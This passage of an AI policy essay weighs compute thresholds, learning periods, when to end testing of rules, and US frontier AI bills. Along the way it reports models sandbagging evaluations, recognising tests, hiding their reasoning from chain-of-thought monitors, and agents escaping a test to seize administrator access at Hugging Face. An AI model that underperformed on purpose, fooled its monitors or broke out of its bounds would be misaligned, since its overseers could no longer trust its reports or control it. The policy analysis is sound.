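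In a hypothetical example, a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for further training, a total of 9 × 10^25. The model falls below the American threshold even if the law counts both stages. The developer then lets the model think 100 times longer about each question. The model now solves problems it used to fail, but its legal total hasn't changed because the law counts only the operations used for training.

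SB 53 partly addresses the problem by counting the computing a developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. It doesn't count the computing used to run the model, or the gains from giving it better tools or running many copies together, as OpenAI did with the agents in its cyber tests. The EU takes a different approach by letting its Commission classify a model as a systemic risk whatever its training compute. Caputo doubted that this would help much in practice, since officials with limited staff tend to rely on the compute figure.

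In *A Moving Target*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht describes the EU as basing its rules on one picture of the technology after another. The AI Act began with rules for finished products, and lawmakers added general-purpose models at the last minute. The new rules then fit awkwardly when developers moved to longer thinking and frequent updates. He concludes that governments don't know enough to regulate AI comprehensively. He still favours transparency, incident reporting and outside testing, because these work however the technology develops.

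The threshold has held up better for choosing companies than for predicting danger. The few developers with the largest training runs still made the models that caused the best-documented incidents of 2026. Casper and colleagues defend compute thresholds on similar grounds. For a process rule such as registration, they argue, a bad threshold just means that some companies do a little unnecessary paperwork. That argument applies to companies the threshold catches by mistake, but it has little bearing on the dangerous models it misses, such as a small biology model or a cheap open-weight one. The government gets no information about those.

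The natural alternative to a computing-power threshold seems to be a rule that takes effect only when a model reaches some benchmark, which Leicht calls conditional policy. He thinks such triggers will be either too vague to apply or specific enough for developers to train around, and that a model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's work on o3 supports the last concern. In one test, it told the model that a score above a set level would block its release. The model reasoned more about the evaluation as training went on, but not in a version where a low score would block release. Between the end of that training and release, sandbagging in the first version also rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent of samples.

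A law that imposes duties on models with high scores creates the same incentive. Developers and regulators could reduce it by not telling a model the consequences of its score, but models learn from public text, and laws are public.

### Checking an old rule against new models

Nobody can test a rule on systems that don't exist yet, but each year a government can apply last year's rule, exactly as written, to the new models and record what the rule misses. If the rule fails within a year, there is no reason to rely on it for much stronger systems. If it passes, that shows only that it still works after one year of progress.

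The check has five stages:

1. Write down the old rule with its original numbers and definitions, and don't repair it.
2. List this year's models and incidents, including the ones that fall outside the rule's scope.
3. Apply the rule to each and record its verdict.
4. Compare the verdicts with what people know from other sources. Count the dangers it missed, the harmless cases it caught and the cases it couldn't decide.
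5. For each miss, ask whether the cause was the technology or the institution. A new number may fix the first, but only staff, money or legal power will fix the second.

A finding about chains of thought makes a good test case. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported how well 13 models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. The best model succeeded 15.4 per cent of the time. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which managed to avoid the word "chromosome" while reasoning about a genetics problem only 5 per cent of the time. OpenAI found the low success rates reassuring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it from a monitor either.

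Suppose a government had turned the finding into a rule that let developers count chain-of-thought monitoring as a safeguard if the model scored no more than 15.4 per cent. The table applies this rule to three later results from the Astra system card.

| Model | Share of tests in which the model controlled its reasoning | Verdict under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | Monitoring counts as a safeguard |
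| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | Just over the limit |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | Monitoring doesn't count |

The rule did its main job, since it would have clearly flagged Astra. Astra controlled its reasoning so well that when a researcher asked it a trivia question and told it to think about something else, its reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and it still answered correctly. The verdict on Sol is less meaningful because a gap of less than one percentage point could be a measurement artefact. The three scores in the table come from question-and-answer tasks and chains of thought of similar length, while the 15.4 per cent limit comes from a different mix.

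The rule also missed most of the loss in Astra's monitorability, which came from shorter or missing reasoning. The score measures only control over text that the model writes, so a model that wrote nothing could pass easily while giving monitors nothing to read. A better rule would add a second measurement, such as how hard a task the model can finish without writing any reasoning.

The earlier study found that further training reduced a model's control over its reasoning, by more than tenfold in one small open model. A regulator could have inferred that a developer need only test an early version, because the finished model would score lower. That shortcut would also have failed. Within months the trend had reversed, with Astra's control rising during training, and OpenAI is still investigating why.

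OpenAI had promised to publish the score for every new frontier model, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and it kept doing so when the results got worse. Outsiders know about the reversal because of that routine. The procedural lesson, to publish results from the same test for each release, held for later models even though the technical lesson that the score seemed to support did not.

The next table sorts the main lessons from 2026 in the same way. The judgements in the last column are based on one or two steps between model generations, so they should change as governments repeat the check.

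| Lesson | What it depends on | Evidence from 2026 | How far it transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can order a shutdown, and whom to phone | Laws and staff | The legal gaps that exercises reveal don't depend on which model has escaped | Well, while officials can act faster than the incident spreads |
| Publish the same tests for every release | Developers' habits and legal duties | Revealed Astra's control over its reasoning at launch | Well |
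| Report within a fixed number of hours | Staff, and the speed of incidents | Agents reached administrator access at Hugging Face in under 13 hours | The routine transfers, but the number of hours may not |
| Keep dangerous tests off the internet | Network design, and the model's hacking skill | The barrier held in AISI's later test and failed at OpenAI | Partly, because stronger models find more mistakes |
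| Use training compute to decide which models a law covers | How developers improve their models | Misses gains from longer thinking and better tools | Poorly for danger, better for identifying companies |
| Test what a model can do | The model trying its best | Astra could underperform without detection when told to | Partly, while models have little reason to underperform |
| Test how a model chooses to behave | The model not recognising the test | Astra voiced awareness in 41.1 per cent of Apollo's samples | Poorly |
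| Read a model's reasoning as a safeguard | The model writing its reasoning down | Much weaker in Astra than in Sol | Poorly |

The lessons in the procedural rows may also fail because AI agents are getting faster while institutions keep working at their own pace, and a check on models alone won't find this weakness. A 72-hour reporting deadline suits an incident that unfolds over a week. In July, the agents gained administrator access at Hugging Face less than 72 hours after their first command, so a report would not yet have been due even if OpenAI had noticed that command. Officials can test for this problem by running the same emergency exercise twice, once at its normal pace and once with the events compressed into 12 simulated hours. Any step that works only in the slower version, such as waiting for a judge or a foreign ministry to open in the morning, will stop working when incidents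 speed up.

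## Telling a rehearsal from a delay

If a lesson about AI models can go out of date within a year, a government that waits until it has learned enough could wait for ever. Some supporters of immediate binding rules suspect that delay is the purpose of asking governments to learn first. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a company that hopes to avoid rules and a regulator that hopes to write good ones can both ask for more evidence first. To tell them apart, an outsider has to look at what each wants developers and lawmakers to do in the meantime.

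### Who holds the evidence

Casper and colleagues object when people use a lack of evidence to postpone rules that would reveal more about AI, though they have nothing against evidence itself. They give several examples. In 2024 Zoe Lofgren and other Californian members of Congress opposed SB 1047 partly because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties, and Governor Newsom also appealed to empirical evidence when he vetoed it. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants no new rules until people understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

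Such a standard favours AI companies because they can demand proof while holding much of the evidence themselves. In 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and organisational choices that had led to them. Other evidence is missing because subtle harms are harder to measure, and because companies employ or fund many of the people who could study them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI research conference.

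Casper and colleagues argue that other industries used the same tactic in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They promoted biased science and then said the science was too uncertain to act on. In 1965 a cancer doctor testifying on tobacco told Congress to take no action "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco and helped with its campaign, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

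Tobacco is an imperfect comparison because the industry was disputing existing evidence. A year before that hearing, the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. Nobody has equivalent evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. Ozone is a closer comparison, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it, and their prediction led people to look for it.

The alarm also turned out to be justified in all of these cases. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, describes one where it went beyond the evidence. Some advocates had used AI-designed pathogens to illustrate the danger to policymakers. When later studies suggested that current models gave limited help with biology, those advocates lost credibility, which could make officials slower to believe the next warning. Leicht would have spent the first years building government testing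 institutes, which attract far less opposition than binding rules. He concedes that his view is weaker if risks jump suddenly. Cyber risks have come close to doing so, and the US testing institute has since lost two directors in a year, so relying on an institute without a legal mandate to build influence is also risky.

A call for evidence doesn't always lead to inaction. Casper and colleagues fairly criticise a 2024 article in favour of evidence-based AI policy for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had industry ties. But Rishi Bommasani, the article's first author, later co-wrote the California Report, which helped shape SB 53, the law Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047. Critics can reply that waiting a year meant losing SB 1047's audits and liability. Both descriptions are accurate, so neither what people say nor who employs them shows whether they are stalling.

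### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues don't ask lawmakers to act on guesses. They propose 15 objectives that a government could pursue without first agreeing on which AI risks are real, because almost all of them concern what developers must record, report or let others check. Some of them bear directly on the events of 2026:

- **Registration of models, whether or not the developer releases them.** The main model in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased.
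- **Independent risk assessments, with a report on the outsiders' access and methods.** METR's reports in 2026 gave much of this detail, but only because companies had let METR in.
- **Documented shutdown procedures.** A developer would have to record which protocols exist, if any, for switching off a model under its control.
- **Records of computing use.** Officials would learn how much computing power a developer has, who provides it and where it is.
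- **Comparison in court.** A judge could compare a defendant's safety records with those of its competitors, so a developer with thin records would look careless next to a thorough one.

The last objective addresses companies' incentive not to record hazards. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put hazards in writing, since an opponent in court can use an engineer's email against them. Without a duty to keep records, a careful company creates evidence against itself that a careless one doesn't. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, which uses OpenAI's own count of lost control, has probably strengthened this incentive. A duty to document removes the advantage of staying ignorant, and comparison in court makes ignorance a disadvantage.

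In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions and found that the EU had met nine of the 15 objectives and partly met five more. The United States had met one, by having a testing institute. No jurisdiction let courts compare a developer's documentation with that of its peers. California's SB 53 has since met, by a rough count, another six objectives: basic information about models, internal risk assessments, plans for managing risk, security measures, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. That count overstates what the law does, because the law defines an incident so narrowly.

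Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that the duties are too burdensome. They reply that leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding ones. This reply is weaker than it looks, since companies had kept only about half of their promises to the Biden White House when researchers scored them, and a duty is a heavier burden for a company that wasn't going to keep its word. The second objection is that the records could lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues accept this, but say it would happen because lawmakers found the information persuasive, and that a democracy shouldn't need protection from information.

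### The "learning period"

Others have used the idea of learning first to argue for fewer rules. Adam Thierer is a libertarian writer at the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington. He used the institute's website to propose a moratorium in 2024, according to R Street Institute's *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*. In April 2025, Thierer (2025), in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, proposed a version to a House working group that would have limited new federal mandates on AI as well as state ones.

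In testimony to a House committee, Thierer argued that American developers could be squeezed between European regulation and the "Sacramento Effect" of strict state laws. He cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from taxing internet access, as a precedent. He also argued that a pause wouldn't leave people unprotected. R Street Institute's *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* quotes him as saying that states could still pass new laws that applied equally to all technologies. California's case against OpenAI gives this argument some support, because the state relies on its ordinary law on unfair competition and public nuisance.

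The House put a moratorium into H.R. 1, the budget bill that became the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*, which supports the idea, quotes the clause. For ten years, no state, city or county could have enforced a law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Hung (2026), in a law journal published at Georgetown, asks what would have happened to a local technology law in Portland.

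On 30 June 2025 the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, called for a "national learning period on AI". Bradley (2025), its policy chief, argued that the moratorium would give Congress time to write a national framework. The next day the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Winter and Bullock recount that supporters of the moratorium had by then cut it to five years, exempted some laws and limited it to states that took certain federal broadband money.

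A ban that began when President Trump signed the budget on 4 July 2025 would last until July 2035, and would probably have stopped California, New York and Illinois from enforcing their frontier laws. Nobody would then know that SB 53's definition of an incident is too narrow or that an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI followed its own framework, because people found both out by trying to apply the law. Seventeen months after the signing, Congress still has no national framework for frontier AI, and the ban would have more than eight years left. If model task horizons have doubled every four months, they have grown about 19-fold in that time. Gundani (2025) adds that Tennessee's 2024 law against cloning musicians' voices with AI, the first of its kind, might never have passed under such a freeze.

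Winter and Bullock call the moratorium unprecedented because Congress had previously displaced state laws on new technologies only after deciding what the federal policy would be. Thierer's internet precedent weakens this claim a little, since Congress stopped the states there before it had settled on a permanent policy. But the internet law covered only taxes, while the 2025 moratorium covered nearly every kind of rule.

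The precedent also weakens Thierer's case in another way. The internet moratorium was supposed to last three years, but Congress has since made it permanent, as The Washington Times (2024) notes in an article favouring federal preemption of AI rules. People who gain from a pause have a strong incentive to ask for another when it ends.

The idea came back that autumn. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) recounts that a House Republican leader suggested adding a ban on state rules to the annual defence bill, and that a draft executive order with the same aim leaked. Opposition, including from some Republican state leaders, delayed the ban for a few weeks. The article attributes the campaign to "conservative ideology, cash, and China". This is a hostile reading, though supporters openly cite competition with China.

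That December, President Trump signed an order setting a policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI. It told federal lawyers to challenge state laws that conflict with that policy and asked officials to draft a federal law overriding state rules. The order's exceptions, such as child safety, apply only to the draft law, not to the lawsuits. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the states' laws remain in force unless a court or Congress sets them aside. Because the policy is to keep burdens low, federal lawyers could still challenge a state rule even if regulators were learning a great deal from it at moderate expense.

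### Waiting for the problem to take shape

Dean Ball, who proposed licensing private bodies to certify developers and was the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, gave a more careful argument for waiting in a September 2025 interview with Wiblin. He puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 per cent, and takes AI-assisted biological weapons seriously. He is therefore an exception to Winter and Bullock's claim that support for leaving AI to the market typically depends, at least tacitly, on doubt about how powerful AI will become.

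He wants to wait because "regulation invites path dependency". A first rule creates agencies, compliance departments and interest groups that defend it after it has stopped making sense. His example is models that keep learning after release. Developers might achieve this by letting a model take in far more text at once, or by continually changing the model itself, and he thinks the two methods would need completely different rules. He also worries that early rules could harm open-weight models, which might keep power from collecting in a few companies, though he allows that they could turn out to be terrible. He thinks a democratic government is supposed to react to problems, and that it needs more confidence to impose a forecast on millions of people than a person needs to act on one privately.

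The evidence so far supports part of this. Three states have copied the same computing threshold, which Ball expected to become less useful over time. He would rather regulate companies based on their research spending. American companies can deduct that spending from their taxes, so they track it closely and are more likely to overstate it than hide it.

But having no rule also creates path dependency, because companies build products and habits around its absence. This is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. Ball's approach also assumes that problems will take a form people can survive, and he worried less about AI systems going rogue than about AI slowly reshaping society. Ten months later, agents broke out of a test and attacked another company. Nobody had to predict what form that problem would take, but officials did need to be able to see it.

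Ball accepts much of this. He makes exceptions for transparency and whistleblower protection, which he expects to help in almost any future, and for cyber and biological threats that have specific technical solutions. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported SB 53 in 2025, after reasoning models had impressed him. Casper and colleagues agree that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone limits on what developers may build. The two sides agree on much of what to do first, but they differ over how much proof the next step should require, and neither has said what event would settle that disagreement.

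Another criticism is that state experiments burden people who never voted for them. The Washington Examiner objects that California and New York, the states most suspicious of technology, can export their rules to the whole country. Reason (2025) quotes Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, who expects a patchwork of state rules to cost a lot and protect consumers poorly. The magazine adds that large companies can afford the lawyers this requires but start-ups can't, and suggests that this is why Anthropic asks for regulation.

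The burden depends on the rule. A California law that changed how developers train their models would also change the product for Texans, who had no say in it. A law that makes developers publish a safety framework costs Texans only the share of paperwork costs that developers pass on in prices. Nearly all the frontier laws are of the second kind, and their heaviest duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, so few start-ups face them.

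The Washington Examiner counts more than 1,000 state bills on AI, but most bills never become law. The three frontier laws are so similar that frontier developers hardly face the patchwork of rules that critics fear.

### Does "Radical Optionality" suit the industry?

Winter and Bullock oppose a moratorium, but some people suspect that their strategy is also convenient for AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's podcast interview with Bullock, *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, has a segment on "industry convenience concerns".

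Critics can find support in Winter and Bullock's essay. Winter and Bullock promise that the measures would put only "negligible burdens" on companies. They note that no company objected to the basic idea of the federal reporting rule that the government later abandoned, and that some leading developers have asked for audits. They also regard lost innovation as the only serious downside, since they would spend almost any amount of public money. They would therefore leave out any measure that seriously slowed a developer until the danger was plain, and companies would also prefer to put off that argument until then.

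They don't list this charge among the objections they answer, but their writing contains a reply. They want binding duties to report because they don't trust companies to regulate themselves. They point out that a for-profit company puts its shareholders first, and call it a recipe for disaster to rely on voluntary compliance when billions of dollars are at stake. Bullock adds that companies benefit from a capable regulator, because if the public suddenly demands action, a government that understands AI can respond with a narrow rule, while an ignorant one might use a blunt one. Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, apply the same point to Europe, where precaution risks producing rules without the expertise to enforce them.

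Winter and Bullock say that people who want strict rules now should support modest ones and keep campaigning for more, because sweeping measures have no realistic chance of passing soon. This holds only if a modest law doesn't use up the demand for a stronger one. New York is a warning, because it amended its frontier law to bring it closer to California's before any of the law's duties had begun. But after the summer's incidents, OpenAI's leaders, who had fought SB 1047, called for strengthening SB 53.

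LawAI, Winter and Bullock's institute, also became firmer. After the same incidents, its Mackenzie Arnold said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and asked for mandatory incident reporting, power to investigate, and more visibility into how companies use AI internally. These are still mostly ways of gathering information, as in the essay, but a group working for the industry's convenience would be unlikely to ask for investigative powers at that moment.

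So the charge is unfair about motives but partly right about the design. The essay would let governments regulate "when and if it becomes clear that regulation is needed", but it doesn't specify who decides when that is clear. It recommends if-then rules, which take effect when a stated condition occurs, as one flexible tool, but doesn't draft one. A reader commenting on Bullock's article noticed the same gap and called deciding when to use the option the harder problem.

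### Four marks of a rehearsal

Four features distinguish a testing period that can lead to better rules from one that only delays them. A reader can check each feature in the text of a law or proposal, without guessing at anyone's motives.

1. **A binding duty now.** Developers have to do something this year and face a penalty if they don't. Without one, lawmakers learn how companies behave when they feel like cooperating. A duty on somebody else, such as a ban on state legislation, doesn't count.
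2. **An end date.** On a fixed day, lawmakers have to strengthen the light rule, keep it or drop it. The date belongs to the waiting. If the light rule itself simply expired, anyone who wanted no rules would only have to sit still.
3. **A trigger for stronger rules.** The law names an event that brings in a stricter duty before the end date, and the stricter duty is already written. Otherwise there is always room to say that the evidence isn't strong enough.
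4. **Published results.** The government or an independent body regularly publishes what the trial has found, including the unflattering parts, so that the companies holding the evidence don't also decide what it amounts to.

The table applies the marks to the House's moratorium, SB 53, the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, and the proposal in "Radical Optionality."

| Case | Binding duty on developers now | End date | Trigger for stronger rules | Published results | Outcome |
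|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | No, it bound only states and local governments | Yes, after ten years | None in the clause | None in the clause | A delay |
| SB 53 | Yes | No, only a yearly review that legislators can ignore | No | Partly: developers' documents are public, but incident data will be anonymised and combined | A real trial that could run indefinitely |
| White House Accord | No | No, its dates are for the companies' own steps | None announced | No duty to publish auditors' findings | A promise, with nothing yet to test |
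| "Radical Optionality" | Yes, mainly transparency and reporting | No | Not a specific one | Partly: some information public, the rest for officials | A real trial that could run indefinitely |

None of the four has a trigger, and only one has an end date, which was set a decade away. SB 53 and "Radical Optionality" would both make companies do things they could otherwise stop doing, so neither is merely a delay at present. But people who suspect them of being delays have a point about the future, because neither has a trigger or an end date that would force a decision.

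California could add a trigger to SB 53 without rewriting much of it. Suppose the law had required every large developer to have yearly outside audits, starting six months after any large developer's AI agent entered an outside organisation's systems without permission. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July 2026, so the audits would have started in January 2027, a year before those in Illinois. An event like this is harder to game than a benchmark score, which a developer can influence through training. But the trigger would reward a company for not noticing an intrusion, so a report from the victim, or from anyone else who could prove it, would also have to count.

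The four marks test a proposal's form, so a determined lobbyist could satisfy them all with something useless, such as a one-page annual filing and a trigger of 50 deaths. They can also count against sincere people. Ball's position has no trigger, yet he publicly changed his mind within a year when the models improved. A legislature can't be relied on to do that, because its members come and go and companies lobby whoever is left, so it needs a written commitment more than he does.

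A learning period could pass the test too. Congress could suspend state frontier laws for two years, as long as a federal duty to disclose and report applied from the first day. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would trigger audits early, a federal body would publish findings every six months, and the state laws would resume automatically at the end. Supporters would get the national standard and the pause in state regulation they want. The states would still take a risk, because Congress could extend the suspension, as it did with the moratorium on internet taxes.

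## Deciding when to stop testing and fix the rules

A deadline for a learning period only helps if lawmakers choose it well. Suppose a government has frontier AI rules that work moderately well, and officials expect another year of trials to improve them. They can enact the current rules now, or test for the year and then enact better ones. The danger in testing is that the stakes may rise before the year ends, so that failures can no longer be repaired.

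### A formula for the choice

Let h be the chance that the window closes in any given month. Testing lasts t more months, and the rule that lawmakers then choose takes D months to pass and come into force. For the rule to arrive in time, the window has to stay open for t + D months in a row, which has a chance of (1 − h)^(t + D). The chance that it closes too soon is therefore

1 − (1 − h)^(t + D)

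Nobody has measured h, so the numbers here are only illustrative. With h = 3 per cent and D = 12, the chance that the rule comes too late is 1 − 0.97^12, or about 31 per cent, if testing stops now. It rises to 1 − 0.97^24, or about 52 per cent, if testing goes on for another year.

A rule's effectiveness here means the share of catastrophes it would prevent if it were in force in time. This comparison assumes that a rule that comes too late prevents none. Today's rule has a 69 per cent chance of being in time and next year's has a 48 per cent chance, so next year's rule has to be about 1.44 times as effective to prevent as many catastrophes on average. If today's rule is 50 per cent effective, next year's has to be 72 per cent effective. If today's rule is more than 69 per cent effective, even a perfectly effective rule next year would prevent fewer catastrophes on average.

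D drops out of the comparison. The break-even ratio is 1 ÷ (1 − h)^t, because a slow legislature delays both rules equally. Only the length of the extra testing and the size of h count:

| Monthly chance that the window closes (h) | Same chance over a year | Break-even after 6 more months of testing | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6% | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| 1% | 11% | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.27 |
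| 3% | 31% | 1.20 | 1.44 | 2.08 |
| 5% | 46% | 1.36 | 1.85 | 3.42 |

Much of the disagreement between people who want rules now and people who want to wait is about which row is right. Dean Ball forecasts an 80 to 90 per cent chance of superintelligence within 20 years. If that chance is spread evenly over 240 months and the window closes when superintelligence arrives, h is about 0.8 per cent. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it made the rule 10 per cent more effective, so his patience is consistent with his forecast. But the window could close long before superintelligence, and someone who expects that should use a higher h.

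Early testing is usually the most informative. Suppose today's rule would prevent 40 per cent of catastrophes, six months of testing would raise that to 52 per cent, and another six months would raise it to 56 per cent. At h = 3 per cent, the first six months are worthwhile because they make the rule 1.3 times as effective, and 1.2 times would be enough to make up for the delay. The next six months are not worthwhile, and testing for the full year is slightly worse than enacting the rule now. As a rule of thumb, another month of testing is worthwhile only if it makes the rule more effective by a larger percentage than h.

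### What the formula leaves out

The formula keeps h constant, although cyber ability has jumped between one model and the next. If h rose, a later rule would have to be more effective to justify the wait than today's h suggests, because a delay adds months at the end, when h is higher. Suppose h is 1 per cent for the next 12 months and 5 per cent for the 12 after that. Based on today's h, the later rule would have to be 1.13 times as effective to break even, but the true figure is 1.85.

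Assuming that a late rule prevents nothing understates the value of waiting. A rule that arrives after the window has closed could still stop a later catastrophe, if someone is able to enforce it after the first one. The formula also leaves out the harm a bad rule can do. Ball and Adam Thierer worry about lost innovation and about agencies that outlive their purpose, and anyone who shares these worries should subtract those harms from the early rule's effectiveness.

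A single h also hides differences between domains. Evidence from 2026 suggests that h is higher for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, so a government could reasonably settle its cyber rules while it goes on testing others. The low-stakes period may also end without anyone noticing, since a dangerous ability can exist for months before anyone uses it.

### A provisional rule while testing continues

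So far, the comparison assumes that no rule is in force during testing. A government can instead enact the current design, continue testing, and replace it when a better one is ready.

In the example, the provisional 40 per cent rule would come into force after 12 months and the better 56 per cent rule after 24. The window has a 31 per cent chance of closing in the first year, before either rule is in force. It has a 21 per cent chance of closing in the second year, when the provisional rule applies, and a 48 per cent chance of staying open until the better rule is in force.

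| Plan | Share of catastrophes prevented |
|---|---|
| Enact today's rule and keep it | 28% |
| Test for 6 months, then enact | 30% |
| Test for 12 months, then enact | 27% |
| Enact today's rule now and replace it after 12 months of testing | 35% |

The later rule no longer has to be 1.44 times as effective, because any improvement is a gain. But Ball's argument about path dependency gives good reason to doubt that lawmakers would keep their promise to replace the provisional rule. If they were certain never to replace it, enacting it would amount to ending the tests, and waiting for a better rule would again be worthwhile only if that rule were 1.44 times as effective. If they had an even chance of replacing it, that threshold would be about 1.9. Enacting the provisional rule is therefore the better choice even if the promise is fairly unreliable, as long as the rule does little damage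 of its own.

The United States already has something like a provisional rule in SB 53 and in the New York and Illinois laws modelled on it.

### What should end the testing

Lawmakers can set testing to end on a given date, when a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability (a capability trigger), or when something specified goes wrong (an incident trigger).

A fixed date is the simplest way to decide when testing ends. Companies can plan for it, nobody can avoid it by hiding evidence, and it forces a decision even if the evidence is unclear. But it doesn't change in response to what happens during the trial. If the low-stakes window has a 1 per cent chance of closing each month, the chance that it closes during a three-year trial is 30 per cent, about the same as for a one-year trial at 3 per cent a month.

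Triggers are most useful if the legislature has already passed the stricter duty, so that the event only starts the countdown to the duty taking effect. D might then fall from 12 months to three, and the chance of being too late, if the trigger were met today, from 31 per cent to 9 per cent. Drafting the rule early could instead allow nine more months of testing at the same 31 per cent risk.

The table applies the options to 2026, assuming that a duty already on the books begins three months after the trigger.

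| Stopping rule | When it would have applied | Duty begins | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date: California's first yearly review | January 2027 | April 2027 | Ignores everything before the date |
| Capability: a developer rates a model High in cyber | February 2026 | May 2026 | The developer does the rating |
| Capability: a developer rates a model Critical in cyber | September 2026 | December 2026 | The developer does the rating |
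| Incident: an agent enters an outside organisation's systems without permission | July 2026 | October 2026 | Something has to go wrong, and someone has to notice |

Only the High rating would have triggered the duty before the attack on Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence for capability triggers than it seems, because it is easy to pick the right level in hindsight. OpenAI also gave the rating as a precaution, and might have been less cautious if the rating had brought new legal duties.

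The best trigger depends on the domain. For biological weapons, a government can't wait for an incident, because the first one might be catastrophic, so it needs a capability trigger and outside testers to judge whether it has been met. For loss of control, an incident trigger is more reliable, because models can recognise tests of their behaviour, while the failures of 2026 left records that investigators could read. A fixed date can serve as a backstop in both domains, with the stricter duty beginning at the trigger or the date, whichever came first.

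### How far the rules have converged

Testing can also end without anyone deciding to stop it, if governments copy one design until no alternatives are left to compare. The three state laws have nearly reached that point. New York amended its law in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's, less than three months after California's duties began.

A Utah bill, HB 286, used the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the bill, plans to bring it back.

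In the federal blueprint it published in June, OpenAI called this "reverse federalism", in which the states work out a common design and Congress then adopts it and displaces the state laws. That fairly describes the order of events, but the states agreed on the design before any of them had results. Their agreement is evidence that legislators and large companies can accept the design, but it provides little evidence about whether the design prevents harm.

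### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In Congress, the main attempt to fix the rules began on 4 June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed verifiers to check whether they followed their frameworks and whether the frameworks were good enough. In return, for three years states could not enforce laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models.

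According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years. This makes the sunset clause better than it first appears, because it would give both sides a reason to negotiate. If Congress did nothing, companies would lose their protection from state law on the same day that the public lost the federal duties.

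Critics mainly attacked the preemption. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor of state laws into "a federal ceiling" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In a joint letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the freeze. Fiefia, who signed it, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". If task horizons double every four months, they would grow about 500-fold in three years.

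The sponsors then split the draft into smaller bills. The frontier rules went into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It differs from the draft in several ways:

- The preemption is narrower but permanent. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, which are risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. There is no sunset clause.
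- Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days in the draft. Loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified, although the bill doesn't define the term.
- The heaviest duties would depend on spending as well as revenue. A "very large" developer is one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Ball had also suggested regulating companies by their research spending.
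- A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which SB 53 lacks, and review them every year.

The narrower preemption won some people over. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, had doubts about the June draft. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Purser called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date.

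The bill also contains specific triggers for action. A licensed verifier would have seven days to report if new information or a model's new abilities meant that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary could immediately order a new assessment. If a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. In an emergency, a provisional order could take effect without notice, but it would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison.

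The 72-hour exercise described earlier left open who can tell a developer to switch off a model. An order like that would settle the question. Officials would still have to foresee more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which might be hard to argue on the first day of an escape. An order also binds only the developer and people working with it, so it would do little once an agent was running on an open-weight model elsewhere.

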